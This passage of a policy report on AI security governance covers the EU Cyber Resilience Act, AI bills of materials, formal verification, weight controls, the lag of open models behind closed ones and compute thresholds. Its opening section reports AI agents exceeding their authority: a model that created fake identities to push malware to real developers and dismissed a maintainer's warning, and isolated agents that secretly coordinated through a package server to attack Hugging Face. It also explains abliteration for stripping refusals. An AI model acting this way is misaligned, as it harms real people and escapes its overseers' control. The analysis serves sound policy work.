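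In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, where many open-source projects are developed (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). When a maintainer issued a warning, the model replied that it didn't think the warning was fair (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

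Human attackers have used fake accounts like this before. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that updates were too slow. An AI agent could try the same thing on many projects at once.

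The largest incident began inside OpenAI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents coordinated a July break-in at Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the agents had built their message board on a package server. Such servers store components for other machines to install, so companies often let otherwise isolated machines connect to them. A rule that covered only finished AI products would not address this kind of weakness.

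### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest current design rule for software. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the law covers "products with digital elements", which include most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. An AI company's phone app counts as a product, and the company's own servers count as part of it if the app needs them to work. A chatbot that people use only through a website is mostly outside the Act.

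The Act applies in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin, including those on product design |

From December 2027, a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. It must ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. It must check the components it gets from others and keep a list of at least the main ones. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

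Companies used to decide for themselves whether to disclose most flaws (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must now send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties began on 11 September 2026 (Ireland's NCSC, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*), and the online platform for reports opened the same day (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026).

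The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the platform, according to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The reports it receives will include unfixed flaws, which makes the platform a tempting target, as the wiretap systems were. The Act reduces this danger a little by letting a national response team delay passing a report to other countries' teams. The European Commission set out the security grounds for such delays in December 2025.

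The Act applies to selling products, so it avoids much of the trouble that the encryption rules ran into. A programmer can still publish insecure code as a hobby. A company that puts the code in a product takes on the duty to check it, and wanting to sell in Europe gives the company a strong reason to comply. That incentive would not help much against a hostile state or a criminal developer, who doesn't need a European market.

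### Ingredient lists for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the components of those components. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* recommends using one to find vulnerabilities and manage risks. The need for these lists became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained Log4j, when complete lists would have let them search for it by name.

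In July 2026 agencies from many countries replaced the American guidance of 2021 with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already published extra elements for AI systems in May. These fall into seven groups, which cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model should include its producer, its licence, the model it was adapted from and a hash of its files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a user can recalculate it to check whether the file has changed.

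The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Developers of public models often document them poorly. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to produce bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool gave them an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. That average overstates how much developers document, because every list got full marks for fields the tool requires, such as a version number, and the lowest score was 46.6. The lists averaged only about 20% on documentation about the model itself, such as its limitations and training data, and only 39% named a dataset. Some of the missing information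 may exist in prose that the tool couldn't interpret, but a company checking thousands of models automatically would have the same difficulty.

Even a perfect list would not have identified Mythos 5's package as malware when the model first uploaded it, because a list only shows a company where a component is. Somebody else has to find out that the component is dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the G7 guidance calls such lists "not sufficient" without tools like vulnerability scanners.

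### Proofs for 123 libraries

Lawmakers have generally asked software companies for reasonable care rather than a guarantee, because a guarantee would have cost too much. Formal verification can guarantee that a program has a certain property. Engineers write a mathematical proof of the property, and a small, trusted program checks every step. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

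That cost is falling fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it works:

1. The system takes a library and an existing test program, which calls the library's functions with random data to look for crashes.
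2. It compiles both into one program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. Extra checks in the program turn memory errors into crashes.
3. It automatically writes a theorem stating that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
4. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq verifies it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

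The project covered 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs. Nobody has to read the proofs, so a regulator could accept a proof from a company it distrusts by running the checker itself.

The regulator would still have to read the theorem. Lim and colleagues point out that each test program uses the library in only one way. In their example, the test program uses a library to read once from a 64-byte file, and the proof correctly shows that this never fails. But if another program reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more, the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the file, which could expose secrets in memory. For 29 libraries, they have written test programs that cover every permitted order of calls, and have challenged others to produce the proofs, which will be harder.

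The method is also spreading to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that the two security firms published in October 2026. It covers a complete program for x86, the processor family in most servers. A law could soon reasonably require proofs like these for a few critical components, such as the code that checks signatures on an AI chip's firmware. It couldn't use them to keep out malware in general, because a program can steal passwords without ever crashing.

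### Work for volunteers

VentureBeat notes that small teams, often of volunteers, maintain many of the software components that companies depend on. AI has made it much easier to send them work. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the remaining flaws had been disclosed only recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic.

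Most of the serious flaws that Claude reports seem to be real. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical, and Anthropic says that 90.6% were valid. Maintainers can't ignore reports this accurate, but they still have to understand each flaw, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. They also get worse reports from other people. The maintainers of curl, a tool that moves data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 because they received so many useless reports written with AI.

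The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on companies that sell products. Volunteers who give their code away are generally exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell its maintainer and, if it writes a fix, share it. These requirements could help a lot if companies send working fixes, but if they mostly send compliance questionnaires, some volunteers may stop maintaining their components, which would become less secure.

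Money would help too. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, which supports open-source security, to help maintainers sort through reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. A government that required proofs or complete component lists from volunteers would have to pay for the work or let companies do it.

### Identifiers and stop functions for agents

The GitHub maintainer in the British test was dealing with an AI model using invented identities. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI systems identifiers, somewhat like number plates. A website could use an agent's identifier to find out who was responsible for the agent and where to report harm. The company running the agent would sign each of its requests with a secret key to prevent forgery. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so the technology exists.

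The company should add the signature outside the model, at a gateway that all of the agent's traffic must cross, because a model that can create fake accounts could otherwise leave the signature off. But an agent without an identifier looks like a person, so a website that wanted to exclude unidentified agents would have to make its human visitors prove they were human. That might be acceptable for uploading a package to PyPI, since thousands of companies may then install it, but it would be a large loss of privacy for reading a news site.

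A stop function would let a person halt an agent that was doing harm. The EU's AI Act will require one for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it.

Stopping an agent does not undo its work. If a developer had halted Mythos 5 a minute after it uploaded its package, the package would have stayed on PyPI, and other people's computers could have kept installing it. The developer would also have to revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, and find any programs it had started on other machines. With 1,200 agents sharing a message board, the developer would have to stop nearly all of them, since any still running could read what the others had learned.

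A developer can at least enforce a stop function for agents on its own servers. If someone else runs the model from downloaded weights, they can delete the stop function as easily as a check in PyTorch.

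## Control of trained model files

Controls on chipmaking machines, chips and rented compute make it harder to train a frontier model. But a trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It fits on a portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection.

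*Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's page for Dell customers, lists one compatible type of server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Eight of those chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total, so a single server can hold the whole model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people went on sharing them.

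Even if a model never leaks, a government that makes a developer delete it can't easily prove the deletion to a rival. Barnett explains that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way. Tamper-proof logs could record this normal copying, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, and the developer would have the best opportunity. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and considers releasing a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

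Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would require monitoring even small groups of chips. But Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. A government would therefore have to use a rough proxy such as training compute.

### The export classification for weights

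The United States briefly treated model weights as a controlled item in their own right. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also rationed chips by country, added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the export-control list. The bureau reasoned that a model's design is often public or fairly easy to work out, but its weights are expensive to reproduce.

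Entry 4E091 covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and officials would consider the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The control also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

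The bureau also wanted cloud providers to watch for ways around the control. According to Faegre Drinker, another law firm, a new warning sign for American providers is when a foreign company's US subsidiary trains an advanced model on the provider's machines and then takes the weights.

Open-weight models were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. A company might therefore have needed a licence to store its weights on a server in Brazil, but would not have needed one to publish the same weights worldwide. The exemption made legal sense because US export rules generally don't cover published information and American courts have given some protection to published code. But the control did not restrict the easiest way for a foreign military to get a model, which is downloading a published one.

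The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but the entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the bureau's rule on remote access removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. There is therefore no record of how well the control would have worked.

The government can still restrict particular models, as it did in 2026 when it told Anthropic that two of them needed export licences.

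### Security and staged release

The main protection for closed models is now the developer's own security. In 2024 researchers at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of defence. They thought that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Large model files are a little harder to steal because they take longer to transfer. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. If an intruder could send out only 10 megabits per second without setting off an alarm, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take two weeks to transfer. Compressing the weights first would shorten that time.

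Developers can also release a model in stages, first to testers, then to selected customers and then to the public. A company can pause or reverse any of these stages except the publication of weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse in between. In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

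Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model on its own service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to test the model's hacking ability once the weights were public, too late for the results to affect the decision to publish.

### Hosting sites as gatekeepers

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face. Uploaders can require users to accept conditions or give contact details before downloading, and the site can remove models that break its rules. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse, but copies remained available elsewhere.

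A site like Hugging Face could check very large models more closely, since there are few enough for staff to review each one. It could ask for safety test results before hosting a model. That would give developers a reason to test before publishing, but a developer who refused could use another site. Moonshot already lists Kimi K3 on ModelScope, a Chinese alternative run by Alibaba. Hugging Face's current rules are fairly permissive, since it hosts many modified models whose makers advertise that they have removed the original safeguards.

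### The EU's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts most open-weight models from its documentation duties, but not those above its systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

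Several of these duties make much less sense once a developer publishes a model's weights. Guarding the weights against theft does little when anyone can download them for free, and the developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's server. Testing before release is the duty most likely to help.

The person who later removes the safeguards will probably have no duties under these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

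### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to have reached its score on a general index of ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

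The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. It grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for early 2026.

Three months is probably a low estimate of the lag for the abilities that worry governments most. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, gives an example in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai rated its open model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on an unpublished CAISI test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

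At hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a model to carry out a long plan. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in October.

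### What a regulator can do in a few months

AISI regards the lag between closed models and downloadable ones as time to prepare. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equivalent model without safeguards. A few months is enough to repair important software, but not to pass most laws or put new security features into chips, and some biological threats may not involve a flaw that can be repaired.

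Fixes can also help attackers, because open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to deliver updates much faster, as well as write more of them.

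A government gets more time if it can test closed models before their release. The United States began a voluntary review process in July 2026, Semafor reports. Rules on chips and cloud services might also delay the release of powerful open models by restricting compute. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

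### Evidence of misuse

Laboratory tests show that open models could help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. The safety organisation SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The results probably differ because CAISI's first set of requests was openly malicious.

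Refusals matter less for open models because users can disable them. In a technique called abliteration, users identify the pattern of activity inside a model that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. Developers of closed models can also watch for suspicious requests and ban customers, but these defences don't work on a model running on someone else's machine.

Open models can also make attacks cheaper. AISI calculates that a long attempt to attack a simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these tests don't show how often an attack on a well-protected company would succeed.

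The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, examined AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in one month and found almost 3,000 that were illegal under UK law on child sexual abuse. It reported that offenders were using openly available image models.

Evidence about language models is harder to interpret. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could discover this because Claude ran on servers it controlled. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have seen the requests. Counts of known cases will therefore understate the misuse of open models relative to closed ones. In 2024 a US government review concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to justify restricting open weights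 and recommended monitoring the risks, but the models it considered were much weaker than today's.

### The case for openness

Open weights let people use AI without depending on a foreign company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the developer can't withdraw the model or change it without warning.

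Open weights also allow independent scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers without Z.ai's help, and some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights. But outsiders can't tell from the weights alone how a developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

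Competition is the most disputed benefit. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted an open letter in favour of open weights, signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia gains business and closed developers lose it when more companies run their own models.

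These benefits don't all depend on publishing the most powerful models. A cassava model fits on a phone, while Kimi K3 needs a server that few farmers' groups or small universities could afford. A limit on only the largest and most dangerous models would not affect many of the uses in poorer countries, though researchers and companies would still lose something. The threshold would also have to change over time, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within about a year.

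In July 2026 the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, but backed off, according to The Decoder. It now supports open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models by training on their answers (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). By mid-October it had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

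Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, American or Chinese, to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can offer them on the American market. That would give Moonshot a commercial reason to test its models before publishing them. If it published an untested model, American cloud companies could refuse to host it, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

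## How efficiency gains weaken hardware controls

Hardware controls tend to cover less over time because algorithms improve, developers can spread training over distant sites and reuse existing models, and a model can do better if it computes for longer before answering. Someone who downloads a published model doesn't have to train one. Even without building on an existing model, a developer can now match an older model with much less hardware than its makers needed. Compute thresholds, which impose a legal duty above a set amount of training compute, are the control most exposed to these changes.

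### Better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same ability. Barnett gives a range of published estimates from 3 to 60 times less. Suppose that a model takes 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train today. If the requirement falls threefold every year, then after four years it is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

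The table shows what other rates would mean for someone training on H100s at 40% of their peak speed:

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after four years | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 98,000 H100s for 30 days |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,200 H100s for 30 days |
| 10 times | 10^22 FLOP | 10 H100s for 30 days |
| 60 times | 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1 H100 for about five hours |

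The last row is hard to believe, and nobody has measured a sixtyfold yearly gain lasting four years. But even the difference between threefold and tenfold yearly gains matters a great deal, because a government might find the 1,200 chips needed after four years at the slower rate but would probably never find the ten needed at the faster one.

The estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists. The threefold figure comes from a statistical model that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024, using data on language models up to 2023. It counts only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, Barnett's institute. The paper sorts models from 2023 to 2025 into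 bands by test score and, in each band, fits a line to the models that used less compute than any earlier one. Efficiency improved 16-fold a year in the median band, and a weighted average of the bands gave about 60-fold.

Each line depends on very few models, so the estimates vary widely. One band implied a twofold yearly gain and another a 30,000-fold gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year.

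One critic argued in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. Without them, the average fell only to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection and agreed that 3× per year was too low, but still distrusted the method.

The two methods also measure somewhat different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers, who can learn from the first model's answers, match something that already exists. That rate is more relevant to a government worried about the spread of a known ability. Epoch AI's best guess for the yearly efficiency gain, counting all stages of training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It suspects that better training data explains more of the gain than better algorithms do. Gundlach's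 *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could explain less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

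If this pattern continues, a developer confined to small clusters will gain less from the same inventions, and a limit on hardware will also slow measured algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23 FLOP.

### Training over the internet

Standard training methods need very fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that these methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second. Nearly all of that time would be spent waiting for data.

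Developers have found ways to send much less. The largest publicly known example is a model with 72 billion weights, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained with up to 20 participants at a time. Each round went like this:

1. Each participant had a full copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained it alone for 20 minutes.
2. It compared its weights with those at the start of the round. From every 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest, rounded them heavily, and saved what was left over for later rounds.
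3. It uploaded these changes to online storage, where a validator tested whether they improved the model.
4. Everyone downloaded the changes that the validator had selected, averaged them and applied them, so that all the copies matched again.

This cut the data in each update by a factor of 146. Participants spent 70 seconds of each round exchanging updates and 94.5% of the time training.

Lidin and colleagues give the connection speeds as at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds look too low, because under the run's settings each update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits per second would take over ten minutes. The exchange would fit into 70 seconds if the connections were about eight times faster, which would still be very slow for a data centre.

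*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used much weaker hardware. It split a model into seven parts and gave each participant only one, so an ordinary gaming card was enough to take part. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed through connections of hundreds of megabits per second, and machines frequently joined and left. For the same computing power, the run achieved 63% as much training as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

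The next table compares the compute used in the main training runs with that used for Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Except for the Agora figure, the compute figures for the runs are rough estimates, based on six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

| Model | Weights | Training compute | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
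| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.006% |

Clark (2026) observes in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. So in 2026, models trained over the internet were almost three years behind the frontier in ability. They used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models.

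The gap in compute between internet training and frontier training may narrow. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10^27, but Bitcoin pays its participants well. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

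Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't remove the need for chips. Covenant-72B's participants used B200s, which are subject to US export controls. For this reason, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) says such controls remain relevant even if training moves out of large data centres. But distributed training weakens any rule that relies on a run being in one conspicuous place, including caps on the links between chips. Twenty groups of eight B200s have a combined total processing performance of about 5.8 million, less than half of what the US remote-access rule allows Chinese customers at a single data centre.

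These projects are also partly centralised. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and Agora has a central program that decides who may join. A government could regulate the companies running those services. Operators who wanted to stay hidden would avoid such services, but they also couldn't recruit publicly, which is how these projects got their chips.

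Large companies might spread training over several sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that companies will build bigger single sites first. A run across a dozen sites would be easy to see, though a regulator would have to add up the compute from all of them.

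### Reuse of existing models

A compute threshold usually counts the operations in one training run. A developer who starts from a trained model needs far fewer operations, because somebody else has already done most of the computation.

In fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B into a chat assistant with 14.8 billion tokens of text. The original training had used 1.1 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning took only about 1.3% as much compute. At that ratio, fine-tuning a model that had taken 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a rule that counted only the compute used in the new training would miss it.

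In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so the saving looks like an efficiency gain even though it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

A regulator could also count the teacher model's training compute. This is fairly easy when one company owns both models. It is much harder when a developer collects answers from another company's service, because the developer may hide where the answers came from and the teacher's training compute may be secret.

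Distillation makes an existing ability easier to copy, but it generally doesn't make the small model more capable than its teacher. Controls on very large training runs can therefore still delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but they do much less to delay copies unless the first developer also restricts who can use the model and how much of its output they can collect.

### Extra computing at the time of use

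Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning uses more compute per answer, but that compute doesn't count towards the training total. With the same original training run, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on a general index of ability when it reasoned first and 41 when it didn't.

Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models performed as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the ordinary model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

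Training a model to reason is also harder to recognise than ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering users' questions, and it doesn't need fast links between machines. When Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way in 2025, the machines making the attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights. A cloud provider looking for the steady traffic of ordinary training could miss most of that work.

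Controls on chips also limit the extra computing done when a model is used, which a training threshold misses. A country with few chips can't run many copies of a model for long, however little compute went into training it. Barnett adds that if a dangerous use needs a lot of inference, it may be possible only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. That would give some protection against a small group, but not against a large company or a state.

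### Large developers still get there first

Algorithmic progress helps the biggest developers too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect equals a 15-fold annual increase in compute with unchanged algorithms. Companies still treat chips as important despite gains in efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

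A simple formula shows how long a shortage of compute delays a developer. If one developer has *R* times as much compute as another, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, the smaller one can match today's larger run after

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

A developer with a hundredth of the compute would be delayed by about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, two years if it improves tenfold and 13 months if it improves sixtyfold. These figures assume that the smaller developer's compute doesn't grow and that it learns new methods as soon as they exist. The delay would be shorter if it obtained more chips and longer if the methods were kept secret.

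Like the lag between closed models and downloadable ones, this delay gives a government early warning. If it knows what the largest developers' models can do, it knows roughly what much smaller developers will be able to do one or several years later. Reports from large developers would therefore be useful even if nobody could stop these abilities from spreading. But the warning depends on how much the government knows about those models, and a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do.

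### Lower thresholds and memory limits

Regulators can change a threshold as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of abilities. The regulator would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level with less compute than any before it, and would keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. In the EU, the European Commission can change its threshold without going through the full legislative process.

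A regulator that wants a compute threshold to cover only the leading developers has to raise it as their training runs grow. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold. But the regulator has to lower the threshold if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

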